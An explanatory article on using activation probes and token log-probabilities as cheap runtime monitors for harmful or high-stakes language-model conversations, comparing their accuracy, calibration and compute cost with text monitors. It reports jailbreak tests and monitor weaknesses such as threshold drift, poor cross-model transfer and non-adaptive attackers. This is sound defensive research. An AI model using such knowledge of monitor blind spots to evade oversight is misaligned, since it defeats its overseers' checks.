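# Activation probes and token log-probabilities as cheap runtime estimators of risk in language models

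## What a probe and a log-probability measure while a model runs

Activation probes and token log-probabilities can be used to estimate risk from a language model's computation. A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the network computes a long series of internal numbers and uses them to assign a probability to each token that could come next. A probe, which is a small classifier fitted to the internal numbers, or a formula applied to the probabilities can produce a score without generating more text. The score may estimate the chance that a user's request is harmful, that an answer is wrong or invented, or that an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code interpreter) will fail at its task.

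A text monitor, the more familiar safeguard, is a separate language model that evaluates the conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every exchange with a model of comparable ability could double the cost of a service. A probe adds far less cost because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed.

Probes began as research tools. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace their popularity to studies from 2015 onwards, in which researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's layers. The same technique was later used to raise alarms on live traffic.

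### From a token to a probability

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer processes a token. An embedding table first turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which the transformer keeps separately for each token position. The stream then passes through many layers, each of which takes a linear projection of the stream as input, computes a result and adds that result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers also carry information between positions, so by the middle of the network the vector at the last word of a question can contain much information about the words before it.

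An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this literature, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. One run through all these steps is called a forward pass.

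A decoding rule then chooses either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, and the model repeats the process with that token added to its input. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) separates the two steps: T = P(x, θ) is the series of next-token distributions for an input x and model parameters θ, and y = f(T) is the text that decoding produces from them. A log-probability is taken from T. It measures how strongly the model favoured a token given everything before it, and computing it requires no training data. A low value can mean that the model lacks a firm answer or that several wordings would serve equally well. Formulas that combine the values over a whole answer have the same ambiguity.

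### A linear probe

A probe takes its input earlier, usually at a middle layer. The simplest version is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights with the same length, and b is a single learned number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

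Suppose an activation has only three entries, h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0), and training has produced w = (1.5, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −1. Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.6. Adding b gives 1.6, and the sigmoid of 1.6 gives a score of 0.83. For a different activation, (−0.4, 0.6, 1.0), w·h + b is −1.5 and the score is 0.18. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

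To set the weights, developers run the model over texts labelled harmful or harmless, store the activations, and adjust w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(score) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. If the toy activation that scored 0.83 came from a harmless text, its loss would be 1.78. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × 0.83 × h from w and 0.1 × 0.83 from b, and the score on the same example falls to 0.73. Developers repeat such steps over thousands of examples to train the probe, leaving the language model unchanged. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) fits the probe by ordinary logistic regression, which takes little work compared with generating the texts and extracting the activations.

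Developers must also choose which layer to probe, and they usually do so by testing on data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of their data and testing on the rest. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It trains probes at six depths between 25% and 85% of the way through the layers and keeps the one that does best on a second dataset from a different source, which favours a layer whose signal carries over to different data.

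### From many token scores to one

The label on a training example usually belongs to the whole text, while the probe formula yields a number at every token. An aggregation rule has to bridge the two. Write s(j) for w·h(j), the raw score at token j of a text with n tokens. The common rules are these, with b and the sigmoid applied to the result:

| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | [s(1) + … + s(n)] / n |
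| Last token | s(n) |
| Maximum | the largest s(j) |
| Exponential moving average | the largest E(j), where E(0) = 0 and E(j) = α·s(j) + (1 − α)·E(j−1) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of [s(i) + … + s(i+T−1)] / T over all starting points i |
| Attention | the sum over j of a(j)·[v·h(j)], where a(j) = exp(q·h(j)) / [exp(q·h(1)) + … + exp(q·h(n))] |

The moving average gives recent tokens the most weight. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5 and apply the moving average only when scoring, to a probe trained with the plain mean. McKenzie and colleagues use a window T of 40 tokens for the rolling means. An attention probe learns a vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a vector v, which determines what each token contributes. Some versions have several such pairs, called heads, or pass each activation through a small neural network first.

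The order in which a probe aggregates activations and applies its weights can also matter. The non-attention probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) aggregate first. Both orders give the same result for the mean and the last token because the probe is linear. The result differs for the maximum because the largest value of each coordinate may come from a different token.

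Different rules for combining token scores can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. In text A, nine of ten tokens have a raw score of −3 and the sixth has +4, as might happen when a harmless document contains one dangerous phrase. In text B, all ten tokens score +0.5. The mean is −2.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so a mean probe ranks B as riskier. The maximum is 4 for A and 0.5 for B, so a maximum probe ranks A as riskier. A rolling mean over three tokens peaks at −0.67 for A, while an exponential moving average with α = 0.5 peaks at 0.55, almost level with B. No rule is correct in general. The maximum responds to a brief signal but also to a single misleading word. The mean is steadier, but a long harmless context dilutes a brief signal.

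The choice among these rules depends partly on when the warning is needed. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four of them on responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The mean did best on complete responses, by a small margin. The rolling mean did best when responses were scored as the model produced them. It caught 91.3% of the harmful responses and raised an alarm on 1.7% of the safe ones, while the mean caught 90.8% and raised an alarm on 8.1%. The rolling mean's median first alarm came 14% of the way through a response, compared with 29% for the mean.

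### Judging a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of a detector's quality. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

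AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an alarm has to use a single one. At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Researchers often report TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 1%, which can look much worse than the same probe's AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but at 1% FPR their best probe caught only 43% of the conversations it was meant to flag. The best text monitor in the comparison caught 55%.

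Because harmful conversations are rare, a low false positive rate is important. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a detector with a true positive rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 43 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Refusing service based on these flags would be hard to defend, but using them to choose which conversations to inspect more closely would eliminate about 99% of the traffic.

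A calibrated score of 0.8 means that about 80% of the cases with that score are positive. A detector can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is therefore risky to read a probe's score of 0.5 as an even chance, even when its AUROC is high.

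All these figures apply to the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it receives in use, which may involve other topics, longer texts, another language or users who try to evade it. A shift may lower AUROC, and it can also change the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while the ranking remains good. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds to give 1% and 5% false positives on a calibration set. On the test responses, the mean probe's actual rates were 3.9% and 19.0%, although its AUROC there was 0.982. A published TPR "at 1% FPR" is therefore a poor guide to false alarms in service unless the paper also reports the FPR on new data.

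A cascade passes selected cases from an imperfect detector that uses little compute to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A prompted language model decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and so uses more compute. McKenzie and colleagues instead forward the cases closest to the median probe score, because they found that a score of 0.5 did not reliably indicate uncertainty, and average the two detectors' scores. They would not recommend this selection rule for a deployed system, where a flag is meant to send a high-stakes case on for further checks.

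### What the score is about

The same formula can be used to estimate different targets, and a good result on one is weak evidence about another. When the target is a property of the request, such as whether it seeks help with a cyberattack, the evidence is in the text, and a careful human reader could in principle label it. Whether an answer is correct, however, depends on facts outside the text. Ou and colleagues test uncertainty scores on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks, where correctness can be checked against an answer key or a set of tests, which are not available in ordinary use.

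When the score is computed, the outcome of an agent's run is still in the future, and it depends on tools and web pages as well as on the model. A probe that predicts this outcome better than chance may only be picking up information already in the log, so it needs to be compared with a forecast made from the log. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests whether activations improve on a forecast based on the visible history of the run. In one of its settings, that baseline forecast combines word statistics, details of the tools and three predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model.

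For every target, a successful probe shows that a classifier can read the information out of the activations, but it does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this limit comes from the method, because researchers train the probe on stored activations after the model is finished, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's success. He cites studies in which probes extracted significant information even from networks with randomised weights. He also reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied. The property was therefore useless for the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it.

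Control tasks offer a partial check. Researchers shuffle the labels at random, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the true labels. A small difference means the probe may be memorising its training set. Linear probes tend to do better on this check than complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them. However, passing it does not show that the model relies on the property.

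An alarm doesn't need that causal claim to be true, as long as the correlation holds in the traffic it screens. But a probe may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that the intentionally low-stakes wording in their training data included phrases such as "minor wound", and similar phrasing sometimes made the probe less accurate in dangerous situations.

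## The cost of a reading compared with the cost of tokens

A probe with such flaws may still be worth running on every conversation if it adds almost no computation to serving the model. Counting operations (single multiplications and additions) gives a first estimate of the added computation.

### Counting operations

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are entries in matrices. To process one token, the model multiplies each entry by a number and adds the product to a running sum. A model with P parameters therefore performs about 2P operations per token, whether it is generating the token or only reading it. For Llama-3.3-70B, this is about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. A linear probe does the same with a single vector of H weights, where H is the model's width, so a reading takes about 2H operations. Llama's width is 8,192, which gives about 16,000 operations. Generating one token therefore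 takes as much computation as about 8.5 million linear readings.

A text monitor with 8 billion parameters performs 1.6 × 10^10 operations for every token it reads. That is 11% of the number the 70-billion-parameter model performed for the same token, and nearly a million times the number a linear reading requires.

Guan and colleagues give formulas for the extra computation that four kinds of probe and a text monitor each need on a text of L tokens. The table applies these formulas to a 1,000-token exchange with Llama-3.3-70B, which uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations for the exchange itself.

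| Monitor | Formula | Operations for 1,000 tokens | Cost of the 8-billion-parameter monitor, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 2H | 16,000 | 980 million |
| Mean probe | LH + 2H | 8.2 million | 1.9 million |
| Rolling-mean probe | 2LH + 2L | 16 million | 980,000 |
| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L | 33 million | 490,000 |
| Text monitor, P = 8 billion | 2PL | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1 |

The mean probe adds up L vectors, which takes LH additions, and then computes one dot product. The rolling probe computes a dot product at every token, plus a little work to update the window's average. An attention probe computes two dot products per token, plus a few operations for the softmax.

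Replacing the 8-billion-parameter monitor with the attention probe saves roughly a tenth of the total computation, which is less than these ratios might suggest. The monitor adds 11% to the computation of the exchange, and the probe adds about 0.00002%. The saving is larger if the text monitor is as big as the model being monitored, or if the operator wants many separate detectors. Ten 8-billion-parameter monitors would together use more computation than the model, while ten probes would still use a negligible amount.

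The formula for the text monitor also gives a minimum, because it covers one pass over the text and no writing. A monitor that reasons in words before its verdict adds 2P for each token it writes, and long instructions increase L. Guan and colleagues kept their fine-tuned monitor close to the minimum by comparing the probabilities of two label tokens, safe and unsafe, instead of generating a judgment.

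The 2P rule omits part of the computation in attention, which compares each new token with all earlier ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, this part takes about 4 × 80 × 8,192, or 2.6 million, operations for each earlier token. It adds 2% to the computation for the next token when there are 1,000 earlier tokens, and it equals 2P when there are about 53,000. A linear reading takes the same number of operations at any length. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, P should count only those weights, so the gap in computation between a token and a reading is smaller.

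### Log-probabilities of answers and of prompts

When a model samples its answer, the log-probabilities take almost no extra computation. Each one is the chosen token's logit minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials that the softmax already computes. If the decoding rule takes the largest logit and skips the softmax, computing the sum takes a few hundred thousand operations, far fewer than the 1.4 × 10^11 needed to generate a token. Methods that sample several answers to the same question need much more computation, because every extra token takes 2P operations.

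Getting log-probabilities for the prompt takes extra computation. The model needs logits only at the last position of the prompt to begin answering, so a serving system can skip the unembedding at all the others. Measuring how probable the user's wording was requires applying the unembedding at every position, which takes 2VH operations per position for a vocabulary of V tokens. Llama-3.3-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so this comes to 2.1 × 10^9 operations, or 1.5% of the computation needed to process the token. This is 128,000 times the computation for a linear reading, because the unembedding amounts to one linear reading per vocabulary entry, but only about 13% of what an 8-billion-parameter monitor would use.

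Applying the unembedding at several depths removes most of that advantage. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, do this at seven layers of a 28-layer model to measure how deep in the network the next-token distribution stays spread out. At the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, seven such readings would take 1.5 × 10^10 operations per token, nearly as many as the 8-billion-parameter monitor. They report that the readings add a single-digit percentage to running time, but the baseline is a sampling procedure that already regenerates parts of each answer many times. On its own, their depth score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

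### What an operation count leaves out

The formulas assume the probe is already trained. Guan and colleagues trained each of theirs on 20,000 labelled responses, and collecting the activations requires running the model over such texts. If the texts average 442 tokens, the mean length in the study's cost comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 5.7 × 10^17 operations to process them. A ready-made text monitor with 4 billion parameters could read some 165,000 responses with the same compute. A large service handles that many responses quickly, but a small one may not, and it also has to pay for the labels, possibly again when the developer changes the model.

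The whole saving depends on access to the model. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A company that buys answers through an API usually gets the text and sometimes the log-probabilities.

Operation counts are also a poor guide to time and memory use. When a model generates text for a few users at once, the processor can spend more time fetching weights from memory than multiplying them. At two bytes per number, an 8-billion-parameter monitor takes up 16 gigabytes, while a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B takes up 16 kilobytes. But the activations must also be stored if the probe will use them later. One layer's activation for one token takes 16 kilobytes, and all 80 layers take 1.3 megabytes per token. Storing activations leaves less memory for the server's key-value cache, which holds attention data for conversations in progress, so the server can handle fewer or shorter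 conversations.

### Measurements on a running server

Spanioli and David (2026) measured these effects in *GATEWATCH* by running 1,000 probes at once alongside Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They used vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, on a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

GateWatch's own probes are small logical rules. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, first converts each activation into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features can be described in a short phrase, such as "promotional offers for insurance". A GateWatch probe turns a few features into yes-or-no values and combines them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. For example, a rule might flag a message as spam if an offer appears anywhere in it and the last word is not a name. The five-gate versions used 3.8 features on average. For each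 feature, the server needs to store only whether it fired at the latest token, has fired at all, or has fired at least twice. It then looks up the result in a table of at most 64 entries.

The comparison covers logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), small neural networks, probes on the autoencoder's features and GateWatch. The table shows the server's throughput with 1,000 probes running, as a percentage of its throughput with none.

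| Probe | One layer, last token | All 42 layers, last token | All 42 layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, activations stored until the end | 98.5 | 92.3 | 85.1 |
| Linear, computed layer by layer | 98.1 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Small neural network | 96.8 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Autoencoder features | 95.8 | 84.8 | 66.1 |
| GateWatch | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.1 |

Based on the operation count, 1,000 linear probes on one layer of this model should add 0.04% to the computation, but the measured loss was between 1.5% and 1.9%. For linear probes over all 42 layers, the estimate was 1.7% and the measured loss was 4.8% or 7.7%, depending on the implementation. The estimate was far too low for the single-layer probes and somewhat too low for the all-layer probes. Still, a loss of about 2% is little reason to avoid using 1,000 probes.

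Much of the difference between implementations came from storage. Storing the activations of all 42 layers, before any probe used them, reduced throughput by 7.2% and key-value cache capacity by 6.2%. Linear probes that averaged over all tokens reduced the cache to 76.5% of its normal capacity when they stored the activations. When each probe instead kept a running total as the layers executed, it computed the same scores and left the cache at 99.3% of its normal capacity.

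Delays under live traffic followed a similar pattern. Spanioli and David sent the server eight requests a second and recorded the 99th-percentile time per output token, a measure of the worst delays users meet. Running probes on all layers and tokens raised this time by 5.5% for GateWatch, 8.4% for linear probes computed layer by layer, 23.7% for small neural networks and 95.5% for autoencoder features.

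GateWatch has little advantage over a well-implemented linear probe in computing overhead alone, and may even be the worse choice. Across 24 classification tasks, linear probes on a single layer reached a mean accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 80.5% for five-gate rules that read every layer and token. The linear probes also kept slightly more throughput. The advantage of the rules is that an engineer can inspect each decision in full, provided the feature descriptions are right. Spanioli and David note that these machine-written descriptions are sometimes vague or wrong. Their serving figures measure only computing overhead, because many of the 1,000 GateWatch probes were synthetic and the competing probes on layers other than the twentieth had random weights. The accuracy tests used standard tasks such as spam, sentiment and paraphrase classification, and none involved live monitoring of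 an agent.

### Spending more on hard inputs

Since a linear reading costs so little, a developer could afford a more complex probe, at least for the inputs that a linear one finds hard. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a classifier that starts as a linear probe and adds terms of higher degree as needed:

score(n) = w₀ + w·z + Σ (k = 2 to n) Σ (r = 1 to R) λ(k,r)·[u(k,r)·z]^k

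Here z is the mean activation of the prompt, and each u(k,r) is a learned direction with a learned coefficient λ(k,r). Squaring a dot product produces terms that multiply pairs of entries in z, just as (z₁ + z₂)² contains 2z₁z₂. The second-degree part can therefore respond to two entries being large together, which a linear probe cannot do. The third-degree part adds products of three entries, and so on.

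The developer trains the polynomial one degree at a time, fitting and freezing the linear probe, then fitting and freezing the second-degree terms on top, and so on. Each shortened version is then a usable classifier. When Oldfield and colleagues trained only the full polynomial, the shortened versions gave unreliable results.

After evaluating each degree of the polynomial, the system applies the sigmoid and stops if the result is below τ or above 1 − τ. With τ at 0.2, it classifies a prompt that scores 0.95 on the linear part as harmful and stops there. If a prompt scores 0.6, the system evaluates the second degree, and if the score then falls to 0.1, it classifies the prompt as harmless. On Gemma-3-27B, this procedure performed about as well as the full fifth-degree polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

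The gains in accuracy were small. Oldfield and colleagues tested four models on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to evade safeguards. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
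| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

Polynomial probes improved on the linear probe by between almost nothing and 1.4 points, although the improvement reached 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt on some models. Performance sometimes fell as the polynomial's degree rose. Scores differed much more between the two evaluation sets. Every linear probe scored above 95 on validation prompts drawn from the same pool as the training data, but lost 10 to 12 points on the separate test set. The polynomial probes lost about as much.

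The computation saved by stopping early is also small in absolute terms. The full polynomial has R = 64 directions at each of four higher degrees, so it needs 256 dot products beyond the linear one. At the width of Llama-3.3-70B, that is 4.2 million operations per prompt, about half the number needed to average the activations of a 1,000-token text. Early stopping saves far more when the second stage is a language model, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a text monitor could serve as a last stage after the polynomial.

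### Probes and text monitors on the same responses

Testing probes and text monitors on the same material is the best way to measure how much accuracy a developer gives up to save compute. Guan and colleagues did this for responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained four linear probes on activations from layer 48, using responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels. The text monitors were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples, and Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a safety classifier that they used as released.

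The test responses came from a different source than the training data. Guan and colleagues attacked the 32-billion-parameter model with two kinds of jailbreak, a role-play prompt called AIM and instructions that discourage refusal. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled each response harmful if it gave usable help. One author checked 624 responses from other models without seeing DeepSeek-V3.2's labels, and agreed with those labels on 98.6% of the responses. Guan and colleagues set aside 89 responses for choosing thresholds and tested on the remaining 346 harmful and 483 safe ones.

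In the table, each pair gives the percentage of harmful responses caught, followed by the percentage of safe responses flagged.

| Monitor | AUROC | Threshold aimed at 1% false positives | Threshold aimed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6 / 3.9 | 98.6 / 19.0 |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7 / 2.5 | 95.4 / 10.4 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8 / 6.8 | 96.2 / 12.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5 / 3.9 | 96.8 / 14.5 |
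| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8 / 0.2 | 98.3 / 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1 / 2.1 | 96.8 / 5.6 |

The best probe ranks 1.8% of harmful-safe pairs the wrong way round, about four times as many as either text monitor, although their AUROCs look close. The gap is wider at the strictest threshold, where the fine-tuned monitor caught more harmful responses than the mean probe and flagged one of the 483 safe responses, compared with the probe's 19. One flagged response is too few to estimate the monitor's false-positive rate precisely, but the direction of the difference is clear.

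The small calibration set is part of the problem with the thresholds. It contained 51 safe responses, so one false alarm is a rate of about 2%, and a 1% target allows none. But the text monitors were calibrated on the same 51 responses, and at the 5% setting their false alarm rates on the test set were 5.6% and 6.2%, while the probes' rates were between 10.4% and 19.0%. In this experiment, the probes' scores on safe responses carried over less well from the calibration set to the test set than the text monitors' scores did. An operator who wants a fixed false alarm rate from a probe would need many more safe examples, preferably from the service's own traffic.

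The study also counted operations on exchanges of about 440 tokens. The rolling probe needed 4.5 million, Qwen3Guard 3.4 × 10^12 and the fine-tuned monitor 7.0 × 10^12. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many operations as the probe. By the 2P rule, the monitored model uses roughly 2.8 × 10^13 operations, so the two text monitors would add about 12% and 25% to its computation.

### Raising an alarm before the response is complete

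A monitor that scores a response as the model writes it could stop the response partway. It also has many chances to raise a false alarm, because a safe response counts as flagged if any of its partial scores crosses the threshold. Guan and colleagues scored each response every 32 characters and set the thresholds from the highest score that each safe calibration response reached. They used the same 346 harmful and 172 safe responses for this test.

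| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The fine-tuned text monitor, which was nearly perfect on complete responses, missed more than two in five harmful ones here and raised the most false alarms. It was trained on complete responses, which may explain its errors on partial ones. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful responses and caught them earliest. The rolling probe caught nearly as many and flagged 3 of the 172 safe responses, compared with 10 for Qwen3Guard. With a difference of only seven responses, the ranking on false alarms is tentative. The alarm positions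 describe only the responses that a monitor caught, and an alarm 14% of the way through a response may still come after the harmful part has begun.

Probes also use fewer computing resources than text monitors for continuous scoring. A rolling probe needs only the latest activation and the last 16 scores. A text monitor that starts from the beginning at each check rereads all the earlier tokens, so with ten evenly spaced checks it processes 5.5 times as many tokens as in a single pass. It can avoid this by storing its attention data for every conversation, but that takes memory.

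### Replaying another model's text

All these savings assume that the probe reads activations from the model that wrote the response. Guan and colleagues also tested probes on a different model. They took responses from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers, fed them through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and probed the larger model's activations. For the Qwen3 model, the text fed through the larger model included the hidden reasoning, while the text monitors received only the prompt and the final response.

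| Monitor | AUROC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | AUROC, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last-token probe | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Rolling probe | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention probe | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The mean probe was the best at ranking the larger model's own complete responses, but it came last on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it caught 24% of the smaller model's harmful responses when scoring complete responses and 2% when scoring partial ones. The rolling probe caught 85% and 77%. On the reasoning model, even the rolling probe did clearly worse than both text monitors on complete responses, although it had more text to work with. On partial responses from that model, it caught 58.7% of the harmful ones, almost the same as Qwen3Guard's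 59.9%, and flagged fewer safe responses.

With replay, the probe also needs more computation than the text monitor, instead of less. Reading 442 tokens with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 × 10^13 operations, eight times as many as Qwen3Guard needs. Stopping at layer 48 of the model's 64 would save about a quarter of the computation. For the smallest model, the check takes about twenty times as much computation as writing the response did. On these figures, an operator without access to the original activations would do better to use the text monitor, which needs less computation and is more accurate on complete responses.

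A further replay experiment tested whether activations contain information missing from the reasoning text. Guan and colleagues collected 1,250 responses from the reasoning model and tried to predict, before the final answer appeared, whether it would be harmful. The rolling probe reached an AUROC of 0.696, and the text monitors, given the same reasoning, reached 0.672 and 0.649. Some prompts had produced both safe and harmful responses. Comparing only responses to the same prompt removes the advantage of recognising a dangerous request, and on that comparison the probe scored 0.597 and the text monitors 0.708 and 0.798. The activations came from a different model than the one doing the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well a probe on the reasoning model itself would perform.

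Guan and colleagues also used the alarms to block responses. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to prefer safe answers, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. The fine-tuning undid much of the safety training, and 50% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Substituting a refusal for every response that the rolling probe flagged cut that rate to 4.2% and raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 10.8% to 12.4%. On a safety-trained version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIM attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time without a monitor and 2.2% with either the rolling probe or Qwen3Guard. For attacks that discourage refusal, the rate fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and to 1.6% with Qwen3Guard, which also flagged fewer safe responses. The attackers did not adapt their prompts to either monitor.

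## Detecting high-stakes conversations with probes trained on synthetic text

Guan and colleagues trained their probes to recognise harmful responses. A developer can also train a probe to find conversations in which a mistake would do serious damage, even if nobody intends harm. McKenzie and colleagues built such a probe in a study released in June 2025 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, for example when a user asks a general-purpose chatbot for medical or investment advice. Most people who ask for such advice are doing nothing wrong, so a flag from this probe is a reason to check the conversation more closely but a poor reason to refuse it.

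### Training data written by GPT-4o

All the original training data came from GPT-4o. When McKenzie and colleagues asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so they had it write pairs of situations first. Each prompt named a domain, a group of people and a factor that could raise the stakes. In one prompt, the domain was the environment, the group was teachers and students, and the factor was permanent harm. GPT-4o described one class that finds a chemical plant discharging waste into the sea and another whose composting project is losing participants. It then turned each pair into two messages, as similar as the situations allowed, in a given tone, language, length and style. In this case, one anxious user asks how to gather evidence against the plant and another asks how to revive interest in composting.

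GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes, and its own confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with stakes between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. It reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, and its most predictive words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low stakes. They removed the messages that contained the most confounding words. The final set had about 8,000 messages, three-fifths in English and the rest in Hindi, German or French.

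### Six ways to combine the token scores

In the final cross-validation, layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better than layer 31, but McKenzie and colleagues kept layer 31, which they had chosen in an earlier run. They compared six probe designs. Five use aggregation rules described earlier: the mean, the last token, the maximum, the maximum of rolling means, and attention. The sixth, the softmax probe, weights each token by its own score:

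score = Σ a(j)·s(j), where a(j) = exp(s(j)/φ) / Σ exp(s(i)/φ)

The constant φ, set to 5 in the study, controls how much extra weight high scores get. A very large φ weights all tokens almost equally, as the mean does, while a very small φ gives nearly all the weight to the highest score. In the earlier example of a ten-token text with nine raw scores of −3 and one of +4, the high token gets 31% of the weight instead of 10%, and the text scores −0.83, compared with −2.3 for the mean and 4 for the maximum.

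The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and their results were similar. All three use every token, and whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. McKenzie and colleagues chose the attention probe for most of their later experiments because it had the highest mean AUROC on their development data, although the softmax probe scored slightly higher on the test data.

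The attention probe's two learned vectors help explain its decisions. In one message, "money" and "launder" scored high for stakes and received high attention weights, so the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" scored high for stakes, but "research" and "purposes" received more attention and lowered the overall score, so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

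### Six outside test sets

To test the probes on different data, McKenzie and colleagues took conversations and documents from six existing datasets.

| Test set | Contents | Examples | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with a model, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic exchanges in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports by doctors | 604 | 785 |
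| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |

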